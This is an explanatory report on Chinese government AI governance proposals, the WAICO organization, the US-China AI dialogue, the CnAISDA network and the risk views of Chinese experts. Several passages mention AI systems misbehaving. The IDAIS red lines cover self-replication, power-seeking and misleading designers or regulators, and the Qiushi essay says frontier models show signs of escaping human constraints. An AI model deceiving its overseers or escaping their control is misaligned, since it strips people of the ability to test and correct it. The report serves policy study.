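# The Chinese Government and Chinese Experts on International AI Safety Cooperation

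## What has the Chinese government proposed for governing AI internationally?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has published a series of proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders, and in 2026 it set up an international organization for this purpose and agreed to a regular dialogue with the United States. Its position matters because Chinese companies, like American ones, supply AI to much of the world. Their open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. One objection to cooperation, the legitimization charge, is that working with China on AI safety lends respectability to its surveillance and censorship. Chinese proposals can also be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety"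 and "security". An official who asks for AI *anquan* may want to prevent accidents or to protect the state, and it is often unclear from the sentence which is meant.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. The English text, which the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven clauses. It is a statement of principles that sets no deadlines, provides no budget and creates no new body.

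In the preamble, China asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese version, which China (2025) submitted again in November 2025 to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety". "Security" is more likely here because the words just before it refer to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock formula in Chinese foreign policy about relations between states.

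Under the second clause, which concerns sovereignty, anyone who provides AI products or services abroad should "strictly abide by" the laws of the receiving country. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". In practice, an American chatbot sold in China would have to follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese model sold in Germany would have to follow German law. The clause has no exception for laws that restrict rights.

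In the fourth clause, China says every state should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". "Social system" is diplomatic language for a country's political and economic order, including one-party rule, and Chinese officials can cite the phrase against foreign critics. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, which would describe a group of democracies restricting access to the technology. Finally, on the supply chain, China objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The clause names no country, but this objection seems aimed at US export rules on advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department had tightened on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement.

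The fifth clause contains most of what a Western safety researcher would recognize as AI safety. China proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter or looser management according to the level. It also calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. These proposals overlap with Western ones, but only in general terms. The clause does not specify who would run the tests, where the risk levels would lie, what would happen to a system that failed, or how a developer could show that a system was under control. The double meaning of *anquan* also applies to the practical demands, since being able to monitor and trace a system helps both an engineer investigating an accident and a censor looking for the source of a forbidden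 answer.

On privacy, China calls for protection of personal data and opposes "theft, tampering, leaking, and other illegal collection and use" of personal information. The word "illegal" excludes collection that a country's own law authorizes, and state surveillance usually has some such authorization. The non-discrimination clause is broader, covering bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender at every stage from data collection to the finished product. Read literally, it would rule out a system that singles out members of an ethnic group, whoever operates it. The Initiative has no procedure for complaints that a government has used such a system.

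China addresses military AI in one sentence, asking all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. Other clauses cover ethical review and the use of AI tools to reduce AI risks. China also calls for decisions based on consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would let almost any government decline a rule it disliked. In the last clause, China calls for developing countries to have more say and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI".

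### The UN resolution on capacity-building

China took capacity-building, the part of this programme on which agreement was easiest, to the United Nations. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries gain the infrastructure, skills and institutions to develop, use and govern AI. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as resolution 78/311, without a vote. China drafted the resolution, and more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. It is not binding, and its provisions use verbs such as "encourages", "calls upon" and "requests".

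The Assembly resolved to narrow the gap in AI between and within countries. Richer countries should offer policy exchanges, technical assistance, training, research cooperation, voluntary joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. They should also transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to hand anything over. The Assembly encouraged governments to write AI into their national development plans, to protect linguistic diversity in the data used to train language models, and to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source systems. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which looks like a milder version of the Initiative's complaint about supply chains. The preamble limits the resolution to the "non-military domain".

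The General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity and to recommend ways to address them. The report was to be funded from existing resources.

The resolution and the Initiative differ most visibly on rights. The resolution uses the phrase "human rights" five times, twice in the titles of older UN documents and three times in the Assembly's own wording. Its third paragraph, for example, states that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected" in cooperation on capacity-building. The Initiative never uses the phrase. It refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" and "the legitimate rights and interests of various groups", and it lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. "Rights and interests" is vaguer than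 "human rights" because it does not refer to any treaty, and a government can decide for itself which interests are legitimate.

So China was willing to sponsor human-rights language when it wanted the support of more than 140 governments. This suggests that Chinese diplomats will accept such wording in at least some cases. It is weak evidence of anything more, because the resolution has no means of enforcement and repeats terms that the General Assembly had already adopted in March 2024, in an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

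The Initiative goes further on safety than resolution 78/311. It has a clause on testing by risk level and a demand for human control, neither of which appears in the resolution's operative paragraphs. A diplomat could therefore support everything in the resolution without taking a view on whether advanced AI might escape human control.

China has since added plans of its own. In the July 2026 speech reported by Xinhua, Xi pointed to an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All and an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative. The second extends abroad China's domestic programme for using AI across the economy. A broader document came out of the 2025 World AI Conference, the large annual meeting in Shanghai. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind".

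### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government proposed a standing organization on 26 July 2025, the day the conference released that action plan. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office presented a white paper, which Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) identifies as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. As its title suggests, the white paper covers global governance in general, including AI. At the press conference, officials announced that China was speeding up the creation of the organization. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, presented the organization as a response to developing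 countries (the "Global South") that want to close the digital divide.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body that is to have its headquarters in the city. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the signatories as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and a larger group of Asian countries, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Neither the United States, Britain nor any European Union member signed.

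Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed the agreement within weeks, on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The organization had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was still preparing to start work.

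WAICO's founding agreement includes both safety and development in its aims. People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organization is to promote cooperation and global governance, "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair", and in this way further the technology's "healthy and orderly development". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists similar objectives but puts wider cooperation first and better access to AI second, ahead of safe and ethical AI.

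The organization's planned work leans further towards development. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a Xinhua report on WAICO's future work, lists three areas. The priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Second, WAICO will connect countries that have AI resources with countries that need them and encourage shared open-source projects. Third, it will support the UN Charter, the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The list does not include testing advanced models or reporting accidents, and the word *anquan* (safety or security) does not appear in the article. Within China, research on the risks of advanced AI falls more to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as the country's counterpart to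 government-backed AI safety institutes elsewhere.

Sun and Zhou also report a reassurance to prospective members that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining it will place no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This wording leaves room for necessary constraints, but the article gives no example of one. Such a platform is more modest than the institution "to govern AI" that China spoke of in 2023. This probably made it easier for 38 governments to join, but it also means that membership is poor evidence that a government has accepted any limit on the AI it builds.

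WAICO's relationship to the United Nations is also ambiguous. The Initiative had placed the future institution "within the United Nations framework", but WAICO is not a UN body and has its seat in China, which proposed it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. The agreement, however, commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 proposal, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports, and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

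Xi's speech that day, 17 July, was more specific about assistance than about risk. China would provide a total of 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. It would also open AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is "secure and controllable". He also said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". The likely target is again American export controls. Asking other governments to take a narrow view of security when they sell chips is in some tension with the Initiative, which gives each government wide latitude over security at home.

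### The dialogue with the United States

WAICO does not include the United States, the country with which China would most need an understanding about the most advanced AI systems. The two countries instead address AI through meetings between Xi and President Donald Trump. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during talks mainly about trade on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for emergencies.

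On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts: the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". The White House was using the term for all AI, although "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, and a dialogue about that would be narrower than one about AI in general.

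The dates for the next exchange also differ slightly, with "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Observers compared it to the Cold War hotline between nuclear powers, which had a fairly obvious purpose, but an AI incident might be a cyberattack by criminals, a model that had escaped its developer's control or a military system that misfired. Without an agreed list of such cases, the channel depends on each side's willingness to use it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). He said the emphasis on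 working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would rest on more than the two leaders' personal relations. On 28 September China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

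Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's "safety risks" and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The second phrase comes almost word for word from the 2023 Initiative. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for action on "AI security risks", an example of how "safety" and "security" are interchanged in English reports of Chinese statements. The same article reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

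Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, has the fullest version. If both governments stand by it, this is the most concrete outcome of the year, and it covers a field that resolution 78/311 had left out. For now it rests on Bessent's description. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with it, but the Chinese readout does not mention military decisions, and neither the American nor the Chinese account provides a text or a way to check compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement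 on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase appears in neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report, so it is not safe to treat it as a separate commitment.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the American lead protected against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and that competition would not affect the military understanding. Chinese officials regard such chip restrictions as "unilateral coercive measures", a term used in the Initiative's fourth clause.

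It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions one. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, but neither government has presented their conversation as the promised session. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

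## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and has Chinese policy on AI risk changed?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's channel for contact with other countries' AI safety institutes. Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025. On its website, it describes its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed account of the association. It is based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media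 reports and Party documents.

CnAISDA gives a platform to several scientists and former officials who have warned about catastrophic risk. It is harder to tell whether they have changed policy inside China, because the Communist Party began writing about AI risk before CnAISDA existed.

### Rival bids and a launch in Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese researchers publicly discussed a Chinese counterpart in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role, according to Singer and colleagues. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. A Shanghai group followed in July, and a Beijing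 institute under Zeng (Beijing-AISI) in September.

Also in September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name was online by then, but it listed no people or organizations. According to DigiChina, AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying in early November that China had not announced its counterpart.

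That month the US Commerce Department convened a new International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. Observers gave DigiChina several possible explanations: the Chinese bureaucracy may have moved slowly, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

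CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. None of the competing groups won outright. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group is a member, but CnAISDA's website lists Zeng as one of its experts.

### A network without its own staff

CnAISDA's members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It is centered at Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. Also at Tsinghua are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign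 minister Fu Ying, who has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. Building it out of existing organizations, as Canada, France and India did with their institutes, meant the Chinese government did not have to choose between rival institutions.

CnAISDA's tie to the state is unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Carnegie researchers' October 2025 follow-up article in AI Frontiers. But no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for CnAISDA. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, though all its members are under state supervision. A foreign institute can therefore assume the government approves of CnAISDA's contacts abroad, but cannot treat a CnAISDA statement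 as a government promise.

The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams, budget or in-house model testing at CnAISDA. The October article reported the same lack of staff and money.

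Singer and colleagues infer from this design and the Party's wider priorities that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions of AI, and less out of deep concern about safety. The evidence fits this view, since CnAISDA made its debut abroad, had a website only in English and placed no new duties on Chinese developers. However, a government seriously worried about American models might also start with a body for talking to foreigners, so the design alone does not establish the motive.

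CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network") puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may be meant for foreign audiences. The Party also usually puts development before *anquan*, so a Chinese reader would probably find nothing odd in the Chinese name.

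Two members make foreign cooperation harder. The US government put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, a month after the Paris launch. Organizations under US jurisdiction may not trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers says the exact limits are uncertain in a technical field such as AI and expects American researchers to be more cautious. Other countries have more freedom. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

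The other is CCID, which coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also has a military-industry arm that offers testing services and helps turn military-civilian innovations into products. A foreign institute that shared sensitive test methods with CnAISDA would have to consider whether the methods might reach that arm. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member because it has had little to do with AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

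### The six-point initiative

In Paris CnAISDA presented a six-point proposal for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages:

1. The United Nations would be the central platform for consultation, while AI safety institutes organized dialogue on common risks and shared good practice. The international community would keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
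2. Countries would work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized crime.
3. Scientists and governments would agree on risks and "red lines", meaning limits that AI must not cross, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments would share information on safety standards and regulation.
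5. Governments would support international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Leading AI countries would help others govern AI, partly through shared platforms for safety testing.

The third point goes furthest. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for testing by risk level but did not mention existential risk. A threshold is also more demanding than a general call for caution, because it sets in advance the level of capability at which someone must raise the alarm. But CnAISDA did not propose a level or say who would measure it. The Chinese text is weaker than the English, because it calls only for "early warning" (预警) of such systems and does not mention thresholds.

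The power to curb dangerous models described in the first point would be hardest to apply to open-source models, because anyone can copy them once they are released. The proposal does not address this problem, although Chinese companies release many open-source models.

### Meetings and tests since mid-2025

CnAISDA's known work since mid-2025 has mostly been meetings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts. The panels discussed technical verification (using technical methods to check whether others are keeping to an agreement) and the risks of many AI agents interacting. AI Frontiers reports that these ideas were probably new to many in the audience.

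A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organized a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described Tsinghua's progress on automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for grading how mature an organization's safety work is. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognize one another's safety standards. The organizers announced no agreement or joint test.

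No joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign institute is publicly known. The international network has run several exercises in which members test the same models together. The multilingual exercise described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is poor evidence either way, because Australia's Department of Industry published that report the day before CnAISDA launched. The network's third exercise, on AI agents, is more relevant. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, but none from China. Unpublished or bilateral work remains possible.

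CnAISDA's members test models themselves. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its evaluations with Inspect, software from the British institute, so Chinese and British testers can compare methods to some extent without formal cooperation. AI Frontiers still considers Chinese safety work far less mature than American work.

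CAICT tests Chinese models on a larger scale. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. CAICT's later research report anonymizes most of the results, so outsiders often cannot tell which company has a problem. Companies sign up for the assessments, and some of the tests concern content security, the political limits on what a model may produce.

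### Policy at home

The clearest case of influence by one of CnAISDA's experts came four years before its launch. In 2021, a Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi's 2023 Initiative contains almost the same demand. Xue's committee may not have supplied the wording, but it had put the idea into an official document before Xi adopted it.

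The Party's next step, in July 2024, also came before CnAISDA. The Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party leadership set out its economic and social plans for five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public-safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks the system should address. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". Singer and colleagues also cite a People's Daily article in which a senior official in Jiangsu province did call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. CnAISDA has no powers over developers, though some observers had expected the plenum's goal to lead to a Chinese safety institute with such powers.

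CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, had a direct part in Chinese companies' safety commitments. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is tied to CAICT, published commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, in which developers promised to define levels of risk that would trigger protective measures. This is good evidence that CAICT helped bring a foreign idea into Chinese industry, though it did so two months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

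In July 2025 companies renewed the voluntary commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, had also signed the original Seoul version, and AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of them had fulfilled it. Compliance was also uneven among companies elsewhere.

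In April 2025, about ten weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may have influenced the leadership's thinking, though no public evidence shows that the launch helped cause the session. The timing fits, and both the Politburo and the Paris proposal called for early warning. But Chinese planners use the same vocabulary for floods and epidemics, and the Third Plenum had already called for a supervision system nine months earlier.

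Official interest in AI risk continued in 2026 and extended beyond people close to CnAISDA. In July Xi promised better laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI controllable, China Economic Review reported. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen's ministry handles counter-intelligence and political security, so its idea of AI risk may be quite different from Yao's. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also from September, found that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

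The strongest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

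The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and the proposed remedies are much milder. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control and repeats the Politburo's call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but also wants each country to choose how it regulates AI. Qing Yuan would start international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Governments that followed this order would put off dealing with the danger presented as most alarming in the essay. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive groupings of countries for the mistrust that holds back efforts to assess risks jointly and limit military AI.

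The essay does not mention CnAISDA, and no public evidence connects CnAISDA's experts with the text. They do have access to the journal. In May, *Qiushi* published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), an article on the frontier of AI and international competition that Yu wrote as president of CAICT. The article opens with Xi's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for China.

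Binding rules have changed less than official language. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their systems, mainly for politically sensitive content. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has taken part in Chinese debates on AI regulation, said in an interview that the rules do not require regular red-teaming for frontier risks. According to the interview, as quoted in ChinAI, the rules for these risks depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

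## What do Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying say about AI risk and cooperation?

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying are among the Chinese experts best known abroad for warning about catastrophic risk from AI. Yao is a computer scientist, Xue a policy scholar, Zeng a researcher in brain-inspired AI and Fu a retired diplomat. In March 2024 all four signed a statement that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They agree less about which institutions should lead the response and whether companies should release powerful models openly.

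### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The 2024 statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements on extreme risks. Yao founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The table's signatures up to 2025 come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

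| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and governance | Yao, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Yao, Xue, Fu |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, at least |

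Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao but not Xue, Zeng or Fu.

The Beijing signatories proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
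- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The line on deception supports the others, because tests are of little use if the system can fool the testers. The line on self-improvement would still allow a system to help engineers build its successor, provided that people approve and take part.

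To enforce the lines, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

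The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account. Zhang later said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. Both accounts come from people involved, and neither names a policy. The wording of later documents is better evidence of influence. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to have ways to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and CnAISDA asked for nearly the same power in its Paris proposal eleven months later. IDAIS ideas therefore probably reached a body that the Chinese government supports, although they have not become Chinese law.

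### Andrew Yao

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of two Tsinghua units and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and his undergraduate "Yao Class" has supplied talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter.

His starkest warning came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Singer and colleagues quote him comparing advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and saying that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. He gave no date or probability and made the warning conditional on inaction, so he was arguing for action rather than forecasting extinction.

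A year later, in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao gave Jin (2025) a more technical reason for concern. He said that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes without theoretical guarantees. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm will always put a list in order, but nobody has a comparable proof of how a large language model will behave.

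Yao is milder at diplomatic events. In Paris in February 2025, he spoke of "risks and challenges" in general terms and praised DeepSeek's low-cost models. He proposed involving poorer countries through a regular dialogue with the leading AI countries and exchanges of students and scholars, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's account of the Paris side event (2025).

In 2026 Yao's views appear mainly in collective texts. He and Xue sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose contributors took part in their individual capacities. The London statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full, is more demanding than anything in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its signatories expect that within a year people with very few resources will have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They want governments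 and developers to set thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". By signing, Yao endorsed binding limits, though he may not hold every sentence of a jointly drafted text as firmly as his own remarks.

### Xue Lan

Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the committee that issued the 2021 ethical norms, and Zeng was also a member. The norms were guidance for people working on AI and had no legal force. Xue says China began with such principles, then passed general laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and then wrote rules for particular technologies such as generative AI.

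In May 2024 Xue and Yao co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science*. They warned of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They wrote that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. Russell, another co-author, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the paper called for strict government regulation in place of voluntary codes written by industry.

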